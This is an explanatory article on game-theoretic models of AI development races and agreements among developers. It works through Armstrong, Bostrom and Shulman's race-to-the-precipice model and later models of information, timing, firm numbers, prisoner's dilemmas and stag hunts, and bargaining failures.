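# Game-theoretic models of AI races and agreements in governance research

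## The first AI race model and how it works

In governance research, an AI race is a competition in which several developers or states each try to be first to build a very powerful AI system, and anyone who takes time over precautions risks falling behind. Since 2013, researchers have studied such races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes also depend on what others decide. They describe a simple hypothetical race, work out how self-interested competitors would behave, and ask what would make them more or less careful.

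Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman introduced the first AI race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. Economists still start from it. For example, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites it for the point that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

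The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* lists the standard parts of a formal model: the players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff function that assigns each player a number for every outcome. The modeller must also specify what the players know when they choose. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the players are development teams, each team chooses how much precaution to take, and the payoffs rank winning, losing and disaster. They solve the game separately for teams that know nobody's strength, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

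Predicting an outcome from this description requires a solution concept, which is a rule for identifying the outcome that the players' choices will produce. Armstrong and colleagues use the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. Once the modeller has a formula for the equilibrium, they change one input while holding the others fixed and see whether the risk of disaster rises or falls. The findings are the directions of these changes, and the percentages only illustrate them, since nobody has measured the inputs.

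### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a capability c, its ability to build the technology apart from any speed it gains by cutting safety. Capabilities are drawn independently at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s, using the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect these probabilities.

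A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much worse a rival's safe success is for a team than its own. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model for competing firms and gives the example of e = 0.4, where a firm regards another firm's win as 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

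A team that wins at safety level s can expect a payoff of s, and a team that loses to it can expect (1 − e)s. Each team therefore wants to win but also has a reason to take precautions, because a safer win has a higher expected payoff. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that if precautions had only downsides, nobody would take them, with or without competition.

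Full precaution lowers a team's score by exactly one point, so μ measures the spread of ability in units of full precaution. If μ is 0.5, a team that drops all its precautions gains more than the largest possible gap in ability. If μ is 4, it gains only a quarter of that gap. The higher μ is, the more the outcome depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

### Solving for the safety level

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues argue that this case was close to the AI research of their day, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which route would lead to a solution.

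If every team chooses the same safety level s, ability alone decides the race, and each team wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

The cut raises the team's score by ε and its chance of winning by ε/μ. This increase doesn't depend on the number of teams. With more rivals, it is more likely that one is just ahead of the team but less likely that it is the only one ahead, and the two effects cancel. Winning rather than losing to a rival raises the team's payoff from (1 − e)s to s, a difference of es. The expected gain is therefore ε × es/μ.

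But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the probability that its AI causes a disaster is now higher by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium a small cut neither pays nor costs, so es/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en),

or full safety, s = 1, when μ is at least en. The disaster risk is 1 − s. If all the teams were more careful than this, a cut would pay, because a careful race makes the prize more valuable. Armstrong and colleagues picture the descent as a ratchet in which each team trims its precautions a little in response to the others, until trimming further no longer helps.

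With e = 1, μ = 2 and two teams, the formula gives s = 1 and no risk. With five teams it gives s = 0.4 and a disaster risk of 60 percent.

When each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', the same weighing of gain against loss applies, except that the loss now depends on how strong the team is. A team would have won anyway only if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/μ) to the power n − 1. For a weak team this is tiny. Its precautions protect a victory that will almost certainly never come, so it gives them up cheaply. Balancing gain and loss leads to the condition es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which chosen safety rises with capability. A straight line through zero satisfies it:

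s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a ceiling at 1.

A team's safety level s is thus proportional to its capability. With two teams and e = 1, a team of capability 1 chooses s = 0.5 and a team of capability 2 chooses full safety. Scores still rise with capability, so the most capable team always wins, and the disaster risk is the average of 1 − s over all the capabilities the winner might have. If μ is below en − e + 1, the risk is 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)). If μ is higher, the risk is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ). For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, both expressions give one third.

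When everyone's capability is public, only the two ablest teams matter. Call them the leader and the runner-up, and let Δ be the gap in capability between them. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going just below s − Δ. That would earn the runner-up about s − Δ, while conceding earns it (1 − e)s. Conceding is at least as good whenever s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader sets

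s = Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is at least e.

With e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.3, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up could win at a safety level of 0.3, for a payoff of 0.3, or concede and receive half of 0.6, which is the same. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a student draft that borrows these rules, adds the tie-break the argument needs, which is that the leader wins ties. The leader therefore cuts safety just enough that the runner-up gains nothing by competing. This means cutting a great deal when the runner-up is close and nothing when it is far behind.

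The average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so the disaster risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. When μ exceeds e, some gaps are larger than the leader needs, and the risk formula gains the term (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ). Two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2 face a 42 percent risk.

The table gives the disaster risk, in percent, that these formulas produce for six races.

| Enmity e | Spread of capability μ | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
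|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 33.3 | 41.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 60 | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 44.4 | 45.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 50 | 77.8 | 66.7 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4.7 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.0 | 26.5 |

### What makes the race more or less dangerous

A higher weight on capability, μ, lowers the risk whatever the teams know, because cutting corners on safety gives them less of an advantage. As μ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues see little room to change μ, since the technology largely determines it. Their only suggestion is to steer research towards technical approaches in which taking risks gives little advantage.

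Lower enmity also reduces the risk in every scenario. Halving e in the five-team race with μ = 2 cuts the no-information risk from 60 percent to 20 percent, though the private and public risks fall only from about 67 percent to about 45 percent. Armstrong and colleagues think people can reduce enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims.

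Bova and colleagues analyzed one such measure, the windfall clause, under which firms commit in advance to donate part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. If the firms pledge half the prize and value the donated half as much as their own profits, effective enmity halves. In the five-team race, this is the change from the second row of the table to the third. If the firms care less about the causes, enmity falls by less.

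More teams usually mean more danger. In the no-information and public scenarios, an extra team never makes the race safer. With private information, it can when μ is high. For example, with e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. A team of any given capability takes fewer precautions when it has more rivals, but the winner is now the best of five random draws instead of two, so it is likely to be more capable, and more capable teams take more precautions. The exception is narrow, since ten teams in the same race raise the risk to 34 percent, because by then even the most capable team skimps on precautions.

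Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would help most, and that splitting teams would help only in very specific situations. The advice about mergers goes slightly beyond the calculation, which compares races with different numbers of teams whose abilities are all drawn from the same range. A real merger would also change the merged team's ability. If the runner-up absorbed the third team and grew stronger, the gap to the leader would shrink, and by the formula s = Δ/e the leader would become less careful.

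The model became known for a surprising finding about information. According to the abstract, the danger increases as teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. Half of this claim always holds: a race in which no team knows any team's capability, even its own, is never more dangerous than the two races in which teams know more. A team that doesn't know its own capability has to choose its precautions as if it were average, with a fair chance of winning and therefore something to lose. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose, so it takes fewer precautions, and a leader that learns a rival is close has to cut safety to stay ahead.

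The other half, that public information is worse than private, depends on the parameter values. With two teams and e = μ = 0.5, the risk is 67 percent under public information and 78 percent under private. In such a race, every team's capability is small compared with the advantage it would give up by taking full precautions, so with private information even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only one third. With public information, low enmity makes the runner-up easy to deter, so the leader can choose a safety level of twice its capability lead over the runner-up. At maximal enmity, the two scenarios carry the same risk for μ up to 1, and private information is safer above that.

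The difference becomes large at high μ. For two teams with e = 1, doubling μ from 4 to 8 cuts the private-information risk to a quarter, from 8.3 to 2.1 percent, but the public-information risk only to about half, from 22.9 to 12.0 percent. The private-information risk falls faster because a risky victory then requires every team to be weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μⁿ. Under public information, the top two teams only need to be close in capability, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ.

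The body of the report is therefore more careful than its abstract. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know where capability and enmity are low, and to keep it secret where either is high. They expect influence over this to be limited, and they add that secrecy can hinder building the trust that lowers enmity. In the 2016 version, they also added a condition to the abstract, saying that the results point towards safer development if they persist in more realistic models.

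### The assumptions that carry the results

All teams choose once, at the same time, so no team can respond to another cutting corners or earn a reputation for restraint. Armstrong and colleagues list a dynamic process among the refinements they left out. They also propose agreements that would move teams away from the Nash equilibrium, but the game gives teams no way to make or keep such agreements, so the proposal rests on judgement rather than the mathematics.

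The model has a single winner, and the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call this a strong assumption, since research involves luck. In their more general model, a lead only raises the odds of winning, and the original rule is the limiting case in which even the smallest lead guarantees a win. The change matters for the surprising result about information, because they find public information less risky than private information unless small leads are close to decisive.

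In the model, any increase in safety reduces speed by the same amount. Cutting safety therefore always improves a team's chance of winning, and without this tradeoff there would be no race to the bottom. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubted that safety and capability trade off so cleanly in practice, and thought the model was mainly useful for probing assumptions and inspiring richer models.

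In the model, disaster is never better for a team than a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that enmity could exceed 1 if teams hated each other enough to prefer disaster, but they set that case aside. Disaster gives every team a payoff of 0, but lower enmity can represent a worse disaster, because teams that fear disaster more behave exactly like teams that resent each other less. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives safe victory a payoff of 1 and safe defeat 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and assigns uncontrolled superintelligence a separate cost C. If disaster is worth −C on that scale, rescaling the payoffs so that disaster is worth 0 and victory 1 makes enmity W/(1 + C). With W = 1, enmity e is 1 if disaster is no worse than safe defeat (C = 0), and 0.2 if C = 4.

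Finally, the model assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other. Its formulas therefore don't cover a race between two allied laboratories and a hostile third, although Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmities as a possible extension. With unequal enmities and public information, the leader's choice of safety level would depend on which team was second as well as how far behind it was. For example, a leader 0.3 ahead could choose full safety against an ally with e = 0.3, but a safety level of only 0.3 against an enemy with e = 1.

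## What later race models found about information, timing and the number of firms

Later researchers replaced several of these assumptions. In their models, the outcome of the race depends partly on luck, competitors can wait, firms must divide a budget between speed and safety, or one firm can learn from another's accident. Some of the first model's results still hold under these changes, but others hold only under particular conditions.

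### Luck and information

To let luck into a race between two states, Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the first model's payoffs and scores but add a contest function, a formula that turns the competitors' scores into chances of winning. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each side has a 50 percent chance of winning, whatever the lead. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning at m = 5 and 99 percent at m = 50.

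Suppose two states know that they are equally capable, and both choose safety level s. At even odds, a small cut ε in safety raises a state's chance of winning by εm/4. By the same weighing as in the first model, the cut gains εmes/4 and costs ε/2. The two balance at

s = 2/(me), or full safety if m is at most 2/e.

When e = 0.9, tied states take full precautions at m = 2, but they choose a safety level of 0.44 at m = 5 and 0.22 at m = 10.

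If one state is ahead, the leader and the laggard have different balance conditions. Let p be the leader's chance of winning, s₁ the leader's safety level and s₂ the laggard's. The leader's condition is m(1 − p)(s₁ − (1 − e)s₂) = 1, and the laggard's is mp(s₂ − (1 − e)s₁) = 1. At m = 10 and e = 0.9, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of about 0.53, the laggard chooses 0.18, and the leader wins 81 percent of the time. The disaster risk is 53 percent, compared with 78 percent when the same states are tied.

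Revealing capabilities therefore makes rivals compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they discover they are close. Which effect dominates depends on m. Luck matters most in a close race, so a fall in decisiveness quickly weakens the reason to cut corners there. States that don't know their rivals' capability have to allow for rivals of every strength, many of them well ahead or well behind, so a slightly larger role for luck changes their odds and their precautions much less.

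This is why public information loses its advantage over private information only when decisiveness is high. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two when decisiveness (m) rises above 6. Even then, the added risk can be small. For the same e and μ, the first model's formulas, which describe the limit of very high m, give a risk of 49.5 percent with either public or private information. With luck included, the no-information race is still never more dangerous than the private-information race.

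Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If both competitors run dangerous tests during the race, the loser can cause the disaster too. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. When neither state knows its capability, e = 0.9 and both contribute equally to the risk, the safety level given by the formula falls by 45 percent. Even a state that cares a great deal about avoiding disaster lowers its own safety level when it races one that cares less.

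Decisiveness is hard to measure, so Emery-Xu and colleagues judge it by how certain the participants sound. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of the route to a bomb, and secrecy, spending and risk-taking had all increased. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, so enmity rose at the same time as decisiveness.

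Their missile example is weaker. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built quickly in response. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The example supports credible disclosure, but it involves a mistaken belief, whereas the states in the model know the true odds even when they don't know the facts.

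### Deploying now or waiting

In the models above, a state chooses its precautions once. In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) instead let two states decide in every period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and in each period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 the technology is safe and always works. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and disaster −1, each one less than in the first model.

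In the interesting case, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. In one illustration, an attempt causes a disaster 11 percent of the time if it uses technology at the limit of the state's knowledge, and 1 percent of the time if it uses technology one level below that. Suppose that an attempt with level-1 technology ends the race, in victory or disaster, 14 percent of the time. New knowledge arrives so slowly in this illustration that a rough calculation can ignore it.

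If only the leader deploys, and uses the weaker version, it wins 13 races in 14 and the other ends in disaster. The laggard's expected loss is then (13e + 1)/14. If the laggard also deploys the only version it has, each state is equally likely to end the race. Out of 28 races, the leader wins 13, the laggard wins 3, and 12 end in disaster, so the laggard's expected loss is (13e + 12)/28. Deploying is better for the laggard if e is above 10/13, or about 0.77.

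At that point the disaster risk rises from about 7 percent to 43 percent. If the laggard caught up, both states could use the weaker version at a risk of 1 percent per attempt. The overall risk would then fall back to 7 percent, so in this case a close race is far safer than an unequal one.

This requires a laggard that is both hostile and capable. If its attempts ended the race 12 percent of the time instead of 14, the laggard would deploy only when e was above 10/11. A less hostile or less capable laggard holds off unless it catches up, so the close race then carries more risk. With e below 1/7, nobody in the example deploys before level 3 and the risk disappears.

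For hostile and capable rivals, Stafford and colleagues reverse the first model's result that a close race is the most dangerous kind. The reversal depends on how a race ends. In the first model, the leader can deter a distant runner-up, but in Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard whose deployment works wins however much more the leader knows, unless the leader has already deployed successfully. They expect that a race would look quite different if one side could pull far enough ahead to end it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), as its title indicates, gives some experimental support to the idea that laggards act recklessly.

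The draft also finds that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. Economists call this risk compensation, meaning that people take more of a risk once it becomes smaller. For example, two states might be tied at level 2, with e = 0.3 and the values that Stafford and colleagues use for their low-enmity case. If the most powerful version of the technology has a 22 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states prefer the weaker version, whose risk is 5 percent per attempt, and the race ends in disaster about 9 percent of the time. If that 22 percent falls to 19, both switch to the powerful version, and the race ends in disaster about 20 percent of the time. Further safety improvements do reduce the risk, but they have to offset this increase before the race is safer than it was at 22 percent.

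Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes hold back a small safety advance until they have a larger one to share. They note that a third country could, in theory, make the world safer by helping a reckless laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get too far ahead to be caught. But they think that reducing enmity, or discouraging both sides from deploying, may well work better. In their model, lower enmity never raises the risk.

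### More firms, or richer ones

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms, rather than states, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm has a limited budget to spend on speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival.

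This model can hold the industry's total resources fixed while changing the number of firms. The first model had no budgets, so each added team was a new competitor with its own ability. Splitting the same resources among more firms moves money from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

A simpler race than theirs shows why. Let n equal firms each put a share x of their budgets into speed. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed, its AI is safe with probability 1 − x, and it gets nothing if it loses. A small increase in one firm's speed raises its chance of winning at a proportional rate of (1 − 1/n)/x, and lowers its chance of a safe result at a rate of 1/(1 − x). Setting these equal gives

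x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1).

In this simple race, each firm spends a third of its budget on speed when there are two firms, 44 percent when there are five and 47 percent when there are ten. The risk of disaster equals this share. A firm with few rivals already accounts for much of the industry's speed, so it gains less by adding more.

As the risk of catastrophe rises, the expected value of winning can become negative. Suppose that safe AGI is worth 1 to the winner and that every firm loses 4 in a catastrophe. At a 10 percent risk, winning is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. At 25 percent it is worth 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, and every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But each firm keeps racing, because if it dropped out it would still face an expected loss of 1 from the risk its rivals create. Here the break-even risk is 20 percent, and the critical market size is the number of firms at which competition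 pushes the industry past such a point.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms or states choose when to deploy. Every player's payoff includes the risk of catastrophe, so that risk cancels out when a player compares moving first with letting a rival move first. It cancels completely only if the danger is the same whoever wins. A firm that expected its rival to be much more careful would have a reason to let the rival go first.

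The effect of extra resources also depends on the critical market size. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI forward. Below the critical size, they also reduce the risk that AGI is catastrophic when it arrives, but above that size they increase it. A plausible explanation is that firms have different reasons to hurry in the two cases. When AGI is worth having, speed brings the benefit sooner, so a firm that can already get there soon gains less from hurrying and can put more into safety. When AGI is a bad bet, a firm hurries to stop others from winning, and extra resources make its rivals faster.

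This complicates a popular proposal to limit developers' computing power. A limit delays AGI whether the industry has many firms or few. With many firms, it also makes the eventual AGI safer, but with few, it could make AGI more dangerous because each firm would have fewer resources for precautions. An explainer from UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three authors work, says they favour reducing the number of competitors and supporting those that remain so that they have room for both safety and capability. Unlike the first model, this one can show how mergers change the competitors' strength. With a fixed pool of resources, each remaining firm gets a larger budget, which helps with safety if the industry is below the critical size.

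Two other policies work by changing how rivals respond. If a firm can credibly commit to going slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors also slow down, and all of them can end up better off. A government project that puts safety ahead of speed can also slow private firms down. The firm's commitment must be credible, and the government project must actually prioritize safety, since a public project that raced like everyone else would be one more competitor. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where firms can change speed at any time, some pauses hold without a credible commitment.

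Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues confirm the first model's finding about the number of firms and identify a clearer cause for it. They also offer an explanation for why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation but keep investing. A firm stuck in a race it would rather not be in has good reason to want rules that slow everyone down.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

Competition doesn't always make firms rush. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can release an AI product now or test it privately and release it later. A release shows everyone whether the product is safe. If it isn't, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws it. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market when its rival follows. Because AI developers build on similar methods, the two products may also share flaws,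 so a firm can learn about its own product from its rival's release.

Suppose each product has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe product with the whole market earns 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs 5 in liability. Releasing without a test therefore has an expected short-run loss of 0.2 (0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2). If both firms release together, they split the market and the liability. The table gives one firm's expected profit over two equally weighted periods. In the left-hand case, private tests catch every flaw, the products' risks have a correlation of 0.5, and a firm that releases early keeps 80 percent of the market. In the right-hand case, tests miss 15 percent of unsafe products, the products are either both safe or both unsafe, and a firm that releases early keeps only 55 percent.

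| First-period choices | Perfect tests, large early advantage | Imperfect tests, shared flaws, small early advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| This firm releases, rival waits | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| This firm waits, rival releases | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Both wait | 0.44 | 0.26 |

On the left, a firm does better by releasing early whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. A larger early advantage and a higher correlation between the products' risks both make it more likely. The correlation matters because, if the products tend to be safe together, a firm is more likely to face a working rival later, and so has more to gain from taking the market first.

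If the risks on the left were independent, each firm would release early only if it expected the other to. Both firms waiting and both releasing early would then be stable outcomes, and fear of missing out could lead them to release early, which is worse. This result depends on the assumption that a firm's first-period loss halves when its rival also releases, because its liability shrinks with its market share. That is reasonable for compensation claims, but less so for a catastrophe that hits both firms in full.

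On the right, by contrast, a firm earns more by waiting whatever its rival does, because a rival's release would be a free and perfect test of its own product. Neither firm releases early, although both would profit if both did. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. In their general case, for a given early advantage, the industry moves from a race to the bottom to insufficient entry as risk rises, and then to a point where no firm would release early even if the firms coordinated.

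"Insufficient" here is judged by the firms' joint profits. When a catastrophe would do great harm to society, Choi and colleagues find that it is usually best for both firms to wait, so free-riding can benefit the public. They would first set liability so that the firms' joint interests match society's. If D is the harm to society and C the benefit to consumers, both measured in units of the firm's profit, the right liability is D/(1 + C). With D = 10 and C = 1, that is the 5 used above. But two firms with exactly that liability still race, as the left-hand column shows, because each wants to be first. Choi and colleagues would therefore also reduce early-mover advantages and make AI systems less alike. Where governments can't do much about either, they see a case for directly regulating risky releases.

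The later models' results qualify the first model's account of a race, but they are narrower in scope. A firm can learn from a rival's accident only if both firms survive it and the harm ends when the product is taken off the market. The first model covers disasters that leave no second period in which to learn.

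## When restraint can hold: game type, bargaining and pacing

Competitors who would all be safer going slowly could agree to slow down, but whether the agreement lasts depends on what each side would gain by breaking it. Researchers usually model this with two simple games. In both, two players each choose to hold back or race, and both prefer joint restraint to a joint race.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player likes racing alone best, then joint restraint, then a joint race, and likes holding back alone least. Racing is the better choice whatever the other player does, so a joint race is the only Nash equilibrium. In a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, the order is the same except that each player prefers joint restraint to racing alone. Each player then does best by matching the other's choice, so joint restraint and a joint race are both equilibria.

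The two games call for different agreements. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by breaking a promise to hold back, even if it is sure the other will keep its promise. An agreement therefore needs enforcement, meaning penalties large enough to change the payoffs. In a stag hunt, a player breaks its promise only if it fears the other will, so an agreement needs assurance, meaning good evidence that the other is holding back.

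### Which game describes the race?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a probability x of being first, where x is below one half. Otherwise the odds are even. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

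The table gives one country's expected payoff when A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25.

| Choices | Payoff | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| This country races alone | 8 − c | 7 | 5 |
| Both race | 6 − c | 5 | 3 |
| Rival races alone | 4 − c | 3 | 1 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when c = 1 and a stag hunt when c = 3. It switches at c = (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 here and equals the extra share of the prize that a country can expect from racing alone. Racing remains the best reply to a racing rival however large c is, because one racing country already exposes both to the full c. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger.

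Another version of the model has many rounds. AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn ordinary returns from AI progress in the meantime. Countries can now punish cheating through a threat known as a grim trigger, under which both hold back until one of them races, and after that both race for good.

Suppose c = 1, and each country earns 1 per round while both hold back, 0.8 while both race, and 1.5 while it races alone. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, holding back is worth 15 to a country and cheating is worth 13. If the chance is 50 percent, holding back is worth 7 and cheating 7.15, so the deal fails. The closer AGI is, the more likely a cheater is to win before the punishment hurts. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance fixed, but countries that expected it to rise would know the deal was going to fail and have less reason to keep it today.

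In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every task, is a stag hunt. They start from the main argument for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they reply, a rival might attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat the strongest militaries would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, it would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. A state that cares above all about its survival would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected others to.

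In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a joint race 1 and holding back alone 0. If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability q, the expected value of restraint is 10q and that of racing is 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better if q is above one ninth. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. How imperfect it can be depends on the payoffs, which they chose only for illustration. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, q would have to be above one half.

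Their argument also assumes that states want only security. A state that valued victory for its own sake might race even if its rival was holding back. The forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) includes this motive. If disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, both compared with nobody building superintelligence, a state benefits from racing alone when the risk of disaster is below 1/(1 + k), or 10 percent for k = 9. The harm from losing doesn't affect this threshold, because a rival that is holding back can't win.

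A commenter on the essay objected that leaders may have personal reasons to race, such as the hope that superintelligence will save them from dying of old age. Suppose that for citizens, disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, but for their leaders it is only three times as bad. At a 15 percent risk, a contest between two countries' citizens would be a stag hunt, but one between their leaders would be a prisoner's dilemma, because the risk is below the leaders' threshold of 25 percent. The essay's author replied that government leaders don't yet see life extension as a reason to race, though the heads of AI companies might. The objection also applies to Katzke and Futerman's third danger, because a concentration of power that threatens citizens may attract the people who would hold it.

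### How the cost of disaster changes the game

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, models two states that each choose to pause or race. The winner's AI is safe if the winner paused, but has a 15 percent chance of causing disaster if it raced. Pausing slows a state down, though it can still win. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a disaster −C, where W is the winner's advantage.

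In this example, two states are equally capable and W = 1, so the loser gets nothing. Roussel and colleagues use σ to measure the role of luck. With σ = 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time. The table gives one state's expected payoff.

| Choices | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races alone | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
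| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| Rival races alone | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |

When C is below about 1.6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 1.6 and about 8.9 it is a stag hunt, and above 8.9 a state does best to pause whatever its rival does. Abraham and colleagues' model has no region where pausing is always best. That region appears here because a state that pauses while its rival races still wins 18 percent of the time, which lowers the overall risk of disaster from 15 percent to about 12.

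Raising the cost of disaster, C, has the same effect as lowering enmity, e, in the first race model, because e = W/(1 + C) on that model's scale. In the example, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when e is above 0.39 and a stag hunt when e is between 0.10 and 0.39.

Restraint looks easier here than it would if states could cut safety by small amounts. With σ = 0.1, the odds of winning are the same as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model at a decisiveness of 10. Under their formula, equal rivals take full precautions only if e is at most 0.2, or C at least 4. At C = 3, a state facing a pausing rival would be worse off taking a 15 percent risk but slightly better off taking a 2 percent risk. An agreement would have to prevent small violations, which are probably also the hardest to detect.

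Suppose instead that the rivals are unequal, and one state has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 a state gains by racing. If C is below about 1.35, both race. Between 1.35 and about 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. Above 3.6, both pause. They don't need to trust each other, because the leader would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard's best reply is to pause too.

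### Why rivals may fail to agree

Two sides may fail to make a deal even when racing hurts them both. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, argues that because war is costly, there is usually some settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon's two main explanations for why they fail to reach it, private information and the commitment problem, also apply to technology races.

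For example, suppose the prize is worth 1, the leader has a 75 percent chance of winning it, and a race does 0.2 in expected damage to each side. Racing is then worth 0.55 to the leader and 0.05 to the laggard. Any deal that gives the leader between 0.55 and 0.95 of the prize, and the laggard the rest, is better for both than racing.

If the laggard has made a secret breakthrough and knows that its real chance is 70 percent, it wants at least 0.5. The leader still wants at least 0.55, so no division satisfies both. The laggard can't solve this by announcing the breakthrough, because a laggard without one could make the same claim, and proving it might give the secret away.

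Even when both sides know everything, the commitment problem can prevent a deal they both prefer, because one of them will later gain by breaking it. Suppose the leader promises the laggard a fifth of the prize for staying out of the race, and a year later the leader's chance of winning has risen to 95 percent. The laggard would now expect a net loss from racing, so the leader can safely break its promise. A laggard that foresees this will race today, while racing is still worth 0.05.

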